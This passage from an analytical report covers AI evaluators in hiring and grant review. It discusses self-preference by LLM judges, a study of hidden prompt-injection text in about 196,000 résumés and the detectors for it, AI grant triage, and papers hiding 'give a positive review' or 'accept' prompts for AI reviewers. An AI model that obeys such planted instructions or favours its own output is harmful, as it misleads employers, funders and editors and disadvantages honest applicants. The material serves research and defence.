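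Labels had a clearer effect. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its rating by 0.43 points, no matter which model had actually picked it. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 AI-written research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten.

The judges in the two hiring studies saw no labels, so labels can't explain those results. Labels could matter at a journal that asks authors which AI tools they used and passes the answer to its AI reviewer.

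### Separating the explanations

A judge could favour its own unlabelled text because it recognises the text, because the style is familiar, or because the text is better. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 study of self-preference, addresses the last possibility by comparing the judge's scores with those of independent judges. But even a comparison limited to cases where the judge's own text is known to be worse can mislead, because a judge that got a question wrong may not be able to tell which answer is right.

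Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate self-preference from this kind of confusion with a swap. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and replace the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Then

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer),

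where the alternative is the same reference answer both times. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, but it also chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so only 19 points were self-preference. On a maths test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33% of the time and other models' about 38%, so it had none. Across 37,448 comparisons, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier, judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

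Xu and colleagues don't report the same swap for résumés, in which GPT-4o would choose between a human summary and one by DeepSeek. But GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so it would probably have preferred them to the human ones at least as strongly as it preferred its own. If so, most of its 82% is a general preference for AI-written summaries.

Some self-preference survives strict controls. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code would pass automated tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and about 2% of those by models from other developers. On tests that both GPT-5 and a comparably capable model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. GPT-5 may have misunderstood a problem in the same way when writing the code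 and when judging it, rather than favouring its own work. On simpler checks, such as whether a text contains commas, only two of the twelve judges had a statistically significant self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also found more support for recognition than for familiarity. On the code task, nine open models favoured their own output when they identified it as theirs (a ratio of 1.88, where 1 means no preference), but not when they did not (0.72). The text's predictability to the judge, a common measure of familiarity, had no consistent effect. The difference between recognised and unrecognised output was smaller on the two other tasks, so recognition is probably only part of the explanation.

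### When submitters know which model will judge them

The cover-letter results suggest that submitters gain little from knowing which model the overseer uses, though they would gain more if judges mainly favoured their own text. An applicant who knows that DeepSeek V4 Flash will judge the application, and writes with it, gains 0.22 points over the average writer. An applicant who knows nothing about the judge and writes with GPT-5-mini gains 0.12 on average. Knowing the judge therefore adds about a tenth of a point, even for the judge with the largest preference for its own letters.

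A tenth of a point can decide a close case, and switching models takes almost no effort, so many applicants might switch anyway. If everyone who uses a model did, they would gain about equally and the ranking would mostly recover, but people who write their own résumés would fall behind. Xu and colleagues also worry about lock-in, where every employer's software comes to favour the dominant model's style. The two-ticket scheme would reduce the advantage of matching the employer's model, because that model rewrites every résumé.

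Using several different reviewers would reduce self-preference but not the effect of tastes they share. If an overseer averages the scores of five models and only one favours the submitter's text, the advantage shrinks to a fifth, but it doesn't shrink if all five like the same style. In a test by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five models from different developers showed less self-preference than its members did individually, but still showed some. The models also need to be really different, because judges can favour other models from the same developer, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that they favour models that behave like them. A panel may not help applicants who write their own summaries, since every large model in the résumé study strongly preferred its own version to the human one.

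## Field measurement: hidden text in nearly 200,000 résumés

In experiments, a hidden sentence of praise can lift a weaker résumé above stronger ones, but experiments can't show how many applicants try it. Surveys and company estimates differ widely. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse in which 41% of US job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star (2025). The Independent adds that the 10% comes from one new system, and that the firm's head of data science thinks the overall share is probably a "single digit percentage". Greenhouse itself estimates that 1% of applications contain hidden text.

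*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang et al., USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) reports the first large measurement of such attacks. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruiting software. Of these, 83,277, dated July 2024 to November 2025, came from a system that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,405, dating back to July 2019, came from several applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications.

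The researchers were not independent of hireEZ, because one of them, Tianlong Chen, was its chief AI scientist when it collected the data (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*). Privacy and contract terms also prevent the team from releasing the résumés, so outsiders can't check the counts.

### Two detectors

Extracted text no longer shows whether a passage was hidden, so both of the team's detectors go back to the page.

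The rule-based detector flags tiny type, text in nearly the same colour as its background, and text that leaves almost no mark on the rendered page. About 2% of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged passages and decides whether each is an attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting.

The page-comparison detector gives GPT-5 images of the pages along with all the extracted text, and prompts it to identify text that isn't visible in the images. This can catch hiding methods that no rule covers. But with long documents, the model sometimes misses details or reports visible text as hidden. Checking 200,000 résumés would also cost about $2,680, compared with $20 for the rule-based detector.

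Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 résumés from the newer dataset. The page comparison often timed out on the others, especially very long ones. The team then checked samples by hand.

| Verdict | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
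| Only the page comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If all 517 flags shared by the two detectors were correct, along with 60% of the 276 raised only by the rule-based detector, the rule-based detector was right about 683 times out of 793, a precision of 86.1%. The page comparison was right 558 times out of 602, or 92.7%. The rule-based detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, odd headers and fragments of watermarks from file-conversion software.

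### What a clean sample of 100 can rule out

Zhang and colleagues take the last row of the table as a sign that missed cases are rare. But 100 résumés is a small sample for this purpose. If a share m of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the probability of finding none in a random 100 would be

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰.

At m = 3%, this probability is just under 5%, so by the usual standard the sample rules out miss rates above about 3%, but none lower. A 3% miss rate across 61,151 résumés would mean about 1,800 missed cases, more than twice the roughly 720 real cases the two detectors found together. The true share in this group could be anywhere from about 1.2% to about 4%. To lower the limit on the miss rate to 0.1%, the reviewers would have to inspect about 3,000 unflagged résumés and find no cases.

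Even the upper end of that range is well below ManpowerGroup's 10%, so missed cases alone probably don't explain the difference. The firm may see different applicants or count hidden text differently. The Greenhouse survey's 41% is easier to reconcile because it counts people who have ever used hidden text. If they used it in one in 40 of their applications, about 1% of all applications would contain it.

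### Why general-purpose detectors failed

The team also tested three existing prompt-injection detectors, which read only the extracted text. The test set had 10,000 résumés, 100 of them with confirmed hidden content. PromptArmor flagged 12 résumés, 7 of them correctly, and PromptGuard flagged 11, 5 of them correctly. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 but flagged nearly every résumé in the set. Its precision was 0.9%, slightly below the 1% expected from flagging résumés at random.

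The comparison is biased towards the new detectors because both had already found all 100 of the positive cases, so it can't show that they would catch more than a rival on a neutral sample. It does show that the older tools, PromptArmor and PromptGuard, miss most of what applicants hide. Those tools look for commands, and most of the hidden passages were ordinary lists of skills or job duties.

### How the rate changed

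The team used the cheaper rule-based detector for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total. The rate was 1.19% in the newer dataset and 0.91% in the older one.

Zhang and colleagues call their count of 2,030 a conservative lower bound, which is true only if the detector missed at least as many real cases as it wrongly flagged. That is quite possible, but the validation doesn't establish it. At 86.1% precision, about 280 of the flags would be false alarms, leaving about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9% of the résumés.

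In the older dataset, which covers six and a half years, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The rate in the newer dataset also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The paper's abstract says that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, which fits the rise in 2024 but not the decline that followed.

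The 2024 rise is probably too large to be due to chance. If the résumés were spread evenly over the period, each half-year would have about 8,700, so the number of flags would have risen from about 60 to about 105. The rise could still partly reflect a change in the mix of employers' systems that supplied the résumés, or a popular template that triggers the detector.

Kingery reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025 and describes the trend as accelerating. This fits the falling rate only if the total number of résumés grew about tenfold. HireEZ received far more manipulated résumés, although the average applicant was less likely to send one.

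The team suggests that hidden text became more common in 2024 because publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants, and later declined because fear of detection made them more cautious. The team has no data on what applicants knew or feared. Some applicants may also have switched to using a chatbot to rewrite the visible text, as the theory of audits would predict, but the detectors can't identify that.

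Differences between groups of applicants were small. In the newer dataset, the rate was 1.26% for people with master's degrees and 1.07% for those with bachelor's degrees. Entry-level and executive applicants were above average in both datasets, and managers had the lowest rates. The rate for PhD holders was about 0.6%, but that figure is based on just 12 flagged résumés. The study didn't measure how qualified applicants were for the job, so it can't show whether weaker applicants hid text more often.

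### Mostly hidden data

A language model sorted the flagged résumés by content. Hidden data without commands accounted for 90.5% of them in the newer dataset and 95.7% in the older one. The most common hidden data was lists of skills, followed by other types such as work experience, certificates and requirements copied from the job advertisement.

That leaves about 140 résumés with hidden commands, or roughly one in 1,400. The headline figure of 1% is easy to misread, and the subheading of Kingery's article describes all of those résumés as containing concealed instructions. Most of the commands were crude. About 60% combined several well-known techniques, and over a quarter were simple requests to hire the applicant. The team found none of the strange-looking, machine-optimized strings that security researchers often study.

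Hidden text in résumés is older than current AI reviewers. Fortune (2024) describes white keywords on a white page as a years-old trick, and Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019. Employers' software was already searching résumés for keywords then, and a program that counts matches between a résumé and a job advertisement can credit a hidden word without understanding the sentence it appears in.

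Hiding skills may also suit newer systems that sort a résumé into fields, because these systems keep a hidden skill but may drop a hidden command. Zhang and colleagues propose this to explain why applicants prefer hiding data to hiding commands, but they didn't test it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) provides some indirect support. It found that smaller models obeyed prompts embedded in web pages up to 8% of the time when the input was plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure. But results from web pages may not apply to résumés, and there is a simpler explanation. Applicants already knew how to hide keywords, and many may have just kept doing it.

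The study also doesn't show how many of these applicants were lying, because the team didn't check anyone's qualifications. A hidden list might repeat skills the person has. Kingery reports Chen's point that the hidden text could have come with a template, so some applicants may not have known it was there.

### No evidence about who got hired

The study doesn't show that hidden text won anyone an interview or a job. The data included no hiring decisions, and the team chose not to test the manipulations on live systems, to avoid harming applicants. People make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, so even if hidden text changed the software's assessment, a recruiter would still have had to approve the applicant.

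People in the industry disagree about whether hidden text works. A ManpowerGroup executive, quoted by Fortune from the Washington Post, said it does and might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. Recruiters in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say it influences neither the software nor the people using it. Neither side gives data, but both could be right about the systems they know, because the laboratory results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model reading the résumé and the content of the hidden text.

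### Tailored letters before and after ChatGPT

Hidden text is probably a small part of how applicants tune their documents. On Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short online jobs, workers wrote about 17% of cover letters in two popular job categories with the site's own AI tool in the months after its launch in 2023. These letters contained no hidden text, so a detector like hireEZ's would not have flagged them. Economists have used the site's records to study how the value of a tailored letter changed once anyone could generate one. The employers reading the letters were human, but like an AI reviewer, they had to infer merit from text that had become easy to produce.

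*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyses about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored each cover letter from 0 to 18 for how well it fitted the job post, based on, for example, whether the worker had read the details and understood the task. Near-copies of a worker's other letters got no credit for tailoring.

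The table compares applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from late March 2024 onwards. The second row shows the price cut that would improve a worker's chances as much as one standard deviation more tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
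| Change in the chance of a five-star finish, per three points of tailoring | +5 percentage points | About 0 |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored letter was a costly signal in Spence's sense, though workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. With the site's AI tool, applications that took longer instead had lower tailoring scores.

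Time spent on an application predicted good work almost as well in 2024 as it had before. But employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter. A worker's reputation on the site, which is harder to fake, also still predicted good work.

The letters' tailoring scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, but the differences were no longer very informative about the worker. An overseer who checks only that scores still separate submissions would miss this kind of failure.

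### Measured and simulated effects on hiring

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if cover letters carried no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages would fall by 5%. Employers would be about as well off as before, because lower wages would make up for weaker hires.

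These changes in who got hired were simulated, not observed. The economists inferred workers' "ability" from their bids and the effort they put into letters, rather than testing it. The economists also assumed that letters become worthless to employers, but in the 2024 data employers still gave tailoring more than half of its earlier dollar value. The actual change in hiring was therefore probably smaller than the simulated one, though employers may have been slow to adjust, since tailoring no longer predicted good work.

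In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the site's April 2023 launch of its writing tool, using 5.8 million bids and a simpler measure of tailoring based on shared keywords. Within a month, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers had dropped sharply, and over the whole period it fell by 52%. The drop was larger among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which favors established workers over newcomers.

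The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because the study covered only the first five months after the launch, and the letters hadn't lost all their value. Overall completion rates could also stay the same even if different people were doing the jobs. The measured harm is therefore to the letter's value as a signal, while harm to the quality of hiring remains a prediction.

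The tool helped weaker writers most, which in theory damages a ranking most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to.

Human employers on Freelancer.com noticed that tailoring cover letters had become easy and soon gave it less weight. An AI reviewer with fixed instructions may not do the same. In Pagan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges that saw only the cover letter still rewarded similarity to the job advertisement three years after the employers began discounting it.

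### When AI help makes people easier to judge

The field data can't show how accurately employers judged the applicants they didn't hire. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, measured accuracy directly in experiments from 2023. They recruited 343 people online who had experience in one of two fields, such as data science or management consulting. Each wrote a pitch for a job or a start-up in both fields, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert in the field.

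Cowgill and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, based on a measure of the evaluators' uncertainty and on the logarithm of their squared errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT mostly made evaluators less sure. The share of judgements that were confident and correct fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%.

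They rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher for quality, but they gave the writers the same average chance of being experts, 45%, with or without ChatGPT. They were also willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research. The writers always produced the ChatGPT version second, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt.

The effect varied with where writers came from. Among those from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT improved non-experts' pitches more than experts', and evaluators' errors rose. Among those from other countries, it improved experts' pitches more, and errors fell by roughly as much on the logarithmic measure. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on the measure of uncertainty. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with weaker English still know their field's vocabulary and can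 use it to guide ChatGPT, while non-experts lack that vocabulary. AI help may have removed a language barrier that had hidden these experts' merit.

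## Field evidence: AI-written grant proposals and AI triage

AI has also made grant proposals less work to write, though they still take much longer than cover letters and far more money depends on them. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute collected figures from 12 funders, which received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The share of applications below the quality threshold was 5%, down from 20% in 2018.

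Rees and Wilsdon accept that nobody yet knows how much of this is due to AI. The quality comparison starts four years before ChatGPT, and funders' budgets matter too. Applications to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it awarded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Worse odds give researchers a reason to apply more often. AI agents could push volumes up further. Rees argues in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that the cost of producing one more application "falls to zero" once an agent can write and submit it alone.

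### AI use and success at two US agencies

The best evidence on whether AI-assisted proposals do better comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*. They obtained all the proposals that two large US universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025, including rejected proposals, which are usually confidential. They also analysed the public abstracts of every award the two agencies made over the same period.

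The researchers estimated AI use from word frequencies. They used abstracts from 2021 as a sample of human writing and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them to produce a sample of AI writing. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new batch, AI probably wrote or rewrote about a quarter of that batch. Combining many words makes the estimate more precise, but a single abstract has few sentences, so the figure for any one proposal is still rough.

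Estimated AI use was flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply. From 2023 on, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI-modified sentences and one with around 10% to 15%.

Qian and colleagues then compared each investigator's proposals with one another, adjusting for year, field and the amount requested. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a famous professor's better chances. At NIH, high AI use (the 75th percentile) was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than low use (the 25th). At NSF they found no significant difference, but there could still be a small one, especially since errors in measuring AI use tend to make real associations harder to detect.

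Proposals with more AI use were also closer to what the agency had recently funded. Among awards, those with high AI use were less distinctive than those with low use, by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. To check whether the difference was only stylistic, Qian and colleagues measured the 2021 abstracts again after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them, and their distinctiveness hardly changed. So the projects themselves seem to have been more conventional. Perhaps the models suggested conventional ideas, or perhaps researchers used AI more when they were proposing something safe. Closeness to funded work can't fully explain the NIH result, because NSF proposals with more AI use were also closer to funded work but didn't do better.

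Qian and colleagues describe all these results as correlations. Comparing proposals from the same investigator doesn't account for other ways those proposals differ. A researcher might work harder on a promising idea, partly by editing the proposal with a chatbot. A resubmission that answers earlier criticism might have both a better chance of success and more AI editing.

The NIH result also mostly concerns human judgement. NIH prohibits its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*). Some reviewers may break the rule, but the 4-point gain is not evidence that anyone fooled an AI reviewer. If AI use did cause the gain, some of it may have come from better proposals. Among funded NIH projects, those with high AI use produced about 5% more papers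 in their first year or two, though the number of highly cited papers did not differ significantly.

### Marker words in funded abstracts

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers more funders and a longer period, from late 2017 to mid-2026. Naser counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appear in 221,425 funded abstracts.

| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | After | Change |
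| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | +52% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | +27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | +54% |

Abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length, so the shift was in word choice. Naser also estimated how far the share of abstracts with unusually high marker rates exceeded what ordinary variation in style would produce. Depending on the cutoff, the excess was 4% to 8% at NSF, 3% to 7% at UKRI and 1% to 4% at NIH. If human style would otherwise have stayed the same, these figures are lower bounds on the share of abstracts written with substantial AI help. All the abstracts come from successful proposals, so they can't show whether AI help improved anyone's chances.

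In 2026 the marker rates at NSF and UKRI fell well below their peaks, while NIH's kept rising. The fall may not mean that researchers are using less AI, because newer models may use fewer of the marker words and people who know about the markers can delete them. Qian and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness, since they calibrated it on GPT-3.5. A researcher who used a newer model, or edited its output carefully, could appear to have barely used AI.

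### Screening with human checks at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona was an early user of AI to screen out proposals before peer review. Its biomedical programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funded 6.7% of them in the round before Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote about it. The foundation trained three small language models on past proposals and their review scores. Each model sorts every new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. If all three choose the bottom class, two people who served on earlier selection committees look at the proposal, and either can send it on to full peer review.

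| Round | Applications | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by people | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 (live) | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |

In the trial, the removals were only on paper and every proposal still went through normal review, so the foundation could see what it would have lost. One of the 86 proposals marked for removal won funding. Removing 86 at random would have lost about five funded projects, so the screening was much better than chance but not perfect. The same check isn't possible for the live round, because nobody fully reviewed the 63 removed proposals. In a later round, the process removed 76 proposals and sent 638 to peer review, of which 34 won funding, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

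The human checkers made mistakes too. During the trial, the foundation gave them 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and they agreed to discard one that later won funding. Both this proposal and the wrongly flagged one were very different from what the programme usually funds. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that the models may flag a proposal because it is unusual, and that checkers have an incentive to agree with the software.

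This makes Qian and colleagues' result on distinctiveness more worrying. If AI-assisted proposals resemble recently funded work, a filter that learned from past decisions will probably favour them, even when applicants aren't trying to beat it. Nobody has tested this, and using a chatbot only to polish the wording might make little difference.

When Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote their paper, applicants removed by the process could not appeal. The researchers wanted to add a way to appeal and to explain the models' verdicts, ideally including which changes to the text would reverse them. Honest applicants deserve that explanation, but it would also help anyone tuning a proposal to pass the models.

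### Half the applications in the CRANE call

CRANE, a UKRI-funded network of cybersecurity researchers, went much further in 2026. Its call for pilot projects offered about £580,000 in total, in grants of up to £50,000. The call document, CRANE (2026), lists seven criteria:

- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
- importance of the security problem
- deliverability
- outputs and legacy
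- value for money
- responsible research

CRANE allowed applicants to use AI to write their proposals and reserved the right to use AI in "initial assessment", with reviewers accountable for their reviews and a panel making the final ranking. The document doesn't explain how an AI would apply the seven criteria, or mention an AI rejecting a proposal by itself.

In late September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had removed half the applications before anyone read them. After criticism from academics, CRANE committed to reassessing every application, as the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October.

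The promise of accountable reviewers did little for a proposal that no reviewer saw. At "la Caixa", two people would have looked at it first. (One of the research topics that CRANE suggested to applicants was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control.)

### What a correlation of 0.26 means for triage

The case for AI triage depends partly on how well AI scores match expert scores. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and physical sciences. Six models with downloadable weights scored the proposals inside a secure system. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each proposal ten times with varied prompts. Its average scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores.

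The model agreed with individual reviewers less than they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.24. Its correlation with the reviewers' average was higher, at 0.26, but averages are easier to match because individual reviewers' quirks partly cancel out.

A standard formula connects the two figures. If a scorer has a correlation of r with each reviewer, and the reviewers have a correlation of h with each other, the scorer's expected correlation with the average of k reviewers is

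r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h)).

With three reviewers and h = 0.242, the multiplier is 1.42. This raises the model's unrounded r from 0.186 to 0.26, which matches the reported result. One human reviewer's correlation with the average of three others would be 0.242 × 1.42 = 0.34. The human therefore does better than the model in both fair comparisons, with 0.24 against 0.19 when each is compared with a single reviewer, and about 0.34 against 0.26 when each is compared with the average of three.

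The gap was wider for members of the final funding panels, who agreed with each other at 0.38 and with the model at 0.14. But they had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably brought their scores closer together.

Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as the chance of picking the better of two proposals. If the reviewers' averages are right, someone using the model would pick correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

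To see what this means for triage, suppose that reviewers disagree only because of random noise around a shared view of merit. The formula, with a very large k, then gives the model a correlation of 0.38 with merit and a single reviewer 0.49. If scores are also normally distributed, rejecting the lowest-scoring proposals would lose the following shares of the best tenth:

| Basis for rejection | Bottom half rejected | Bottom fifth rejected |
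| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 50% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 5% |
| One human reviewer | 17% | 3% |
| Average of three human reviewers | 5% | under 1% |

A model this weak could be tolerable for flagging the bottom fifth of proposals, about the share the "la Caixa" models flagged, particularly if people check the flags. Using it alone to reject half of the proposals would lose nearly a quarter of the best ones. Thelwall and colleagues likewise suggest using such scores to find the weakest proposals for quick rejection, or to replace one reviewer, but not to replace the final panel.

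CRANE may have used a better model. Gemma 3 27B was well behind the best models by late 2026, and it was given only the sections on vision and approach, without the budget or the team's record. A stronger model with the full application might do better, but reviewers disagree with one another, which limits how closely any score can match theirs.

In an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) scored 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma 3 27B's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it saw only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text. With so few proposals the difference could be chance, but seeing the methods evidently didn't help much. If a model judges mostly by topic and framing, its scores depend on the parts of a proposal that applicants can most easily change.

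### Untested: tuning against a grant screener

Neither Carbonell Cortés and colleagues nor Thelwall and colleagues tested deliberate tuning against a grant-screening model, and neither group reports catching an applicant doing it. The nearest work that Thelwall and colleagues cite is a study by Thorne and others, who tested AI reviews of six proposals using structured changes to the text rather than searching for the highest-scoring version. Other tests or cases may exist, but for now the evidence for this concern comes mainly from experiments with papers and résumés.

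The UK scores suggest that a small gain in score could move a proposal far up the rankings. In the largest of the three calls with PDF applications, Gemma's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.31 on a six-point scale, compared with 0.87 for the reviewers' averages. A proposal in the middle of the field that gained 0.31 points would overtake about a third of its competitors. Rewriting only a paper's presentation can raise its score, but this may work differently on grant proposals.

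Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider it possible to "game" their filter with a nonsensical proposal. They aren't very worried, because peer reviewers would reject it and it would only waste the reviewers' time. This argument works for the "la Caixa" design because passing the filter there earns only a full human review. The models also compare each proposal with fixed classes, so a tuned proposal doesn't push out anyone else's. If a funder instead keeps the top-scoring half, every tuned proposal that moves into it displaces another, and no human reads the displaced one.

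### Bans, caps and other responses

In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, which makes them ineligible for funding. The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. NSF, by contrast, holds investigators responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose AI use.

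Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI-written applications "impossible to enforce". The evidence from marker words mostly supports this claim, because a detector that depends on a changing vocabulary is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The continued rise in NIH's rate of marker words is weaker evidence, since many of the 2026 awards probably came from applications that predate the rule.

The cap is much easier to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications. It also restores some of the pressure to be selective that AI removed, since an applicant with six slots has to choose the best of the ideas a chatbot produces. But a cap doesn't stop applicants from tuning the proposals they submit, and it gives them more reason to tune each one.

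UKRI announced eight measures in September 2026, two weeks before the news about CRANE. These include limiting applications to popular calls, having UKRI staff reject weak proposals, and holding interviews for higher-risk awards. UKRI will also use distributed peer review more, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot of this cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

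UKRI's limits often apply to universities instead of individuals. Salmon (2026) points out in *The Challenges of Grant Assessment Reform* that this shifts work to the universities, which must decide whose proposals to send and may choose less well or with more bias. Another of the eight measures, awarding fewer but larger grants for government priorities, would reduce the number of applications but raise the stakes of each. In Frankel and Kartik's model, higher stakes make people's submissions less informative about merit.

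UKRI is more cautious than CRANE about AI assessment. It will start with a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. This can reveal ordinary errors without harming any applicant. But those applicants had no UKRI screening model to tune their proposals against, so even excellent results wouldn't show how the AI would perform once applicants knew about it.

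Under its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UKRI can also punish misconduct by rejecting an offender's applications and barring them from applying again, even indefinitely. That might deter someone from inventing preliminary results, but not from rewriting a proposal in ways the rules allow.

Rees and Wilsdon would rather give less weight to the written proposal and more to the researchers and their past work, with AI helping to compare records and draw up shortlists. A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, but relying on it would favour established researchers. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly came to rely more on reputation scores. Publication counts may also become less informative as AI makes papers easier to write. Interviews give newcomers a better chance, because an applicant who has thought a project through can answer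 unexpected questions about it. But they take a lot of expert time, and UKRI plans to use them only where it needs extra assurance.

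## Case reports: hidden instructions in papers and court filings

Some authors have deliberately tuned research papers to pass AI reviewers. These cases are documented because they left hidden instructions in files that anyone could download. No such cases have been documented for grant proposals so far.

The first cases became public on 1 July 2025. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). The 17 papers were mostly in computer science, and all were arXiv preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* lists KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, Waseda University in Japan and Columbia University among the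 lead authors' institutions. The instructions were in white or very small type, in one case at the end of the abstract and in another in the results section.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) describes a search on 7 July 2025 that found 18 manuscripts containing hidden prompts. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, sorted the prompts into four types.

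| Type of prompt | Manuscripts | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive review | 10 | Praise only, or praise with no negatives |
| Accept paper | 3 | A recommendation to accept, addressed to the reader "as a language model" |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Four major strengths to praise and four trivial faults to mention |

Many of the prompts were identical or nearly so, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another. Some of this similarity may come from the search, since Lin looked for phrases like those already reported.

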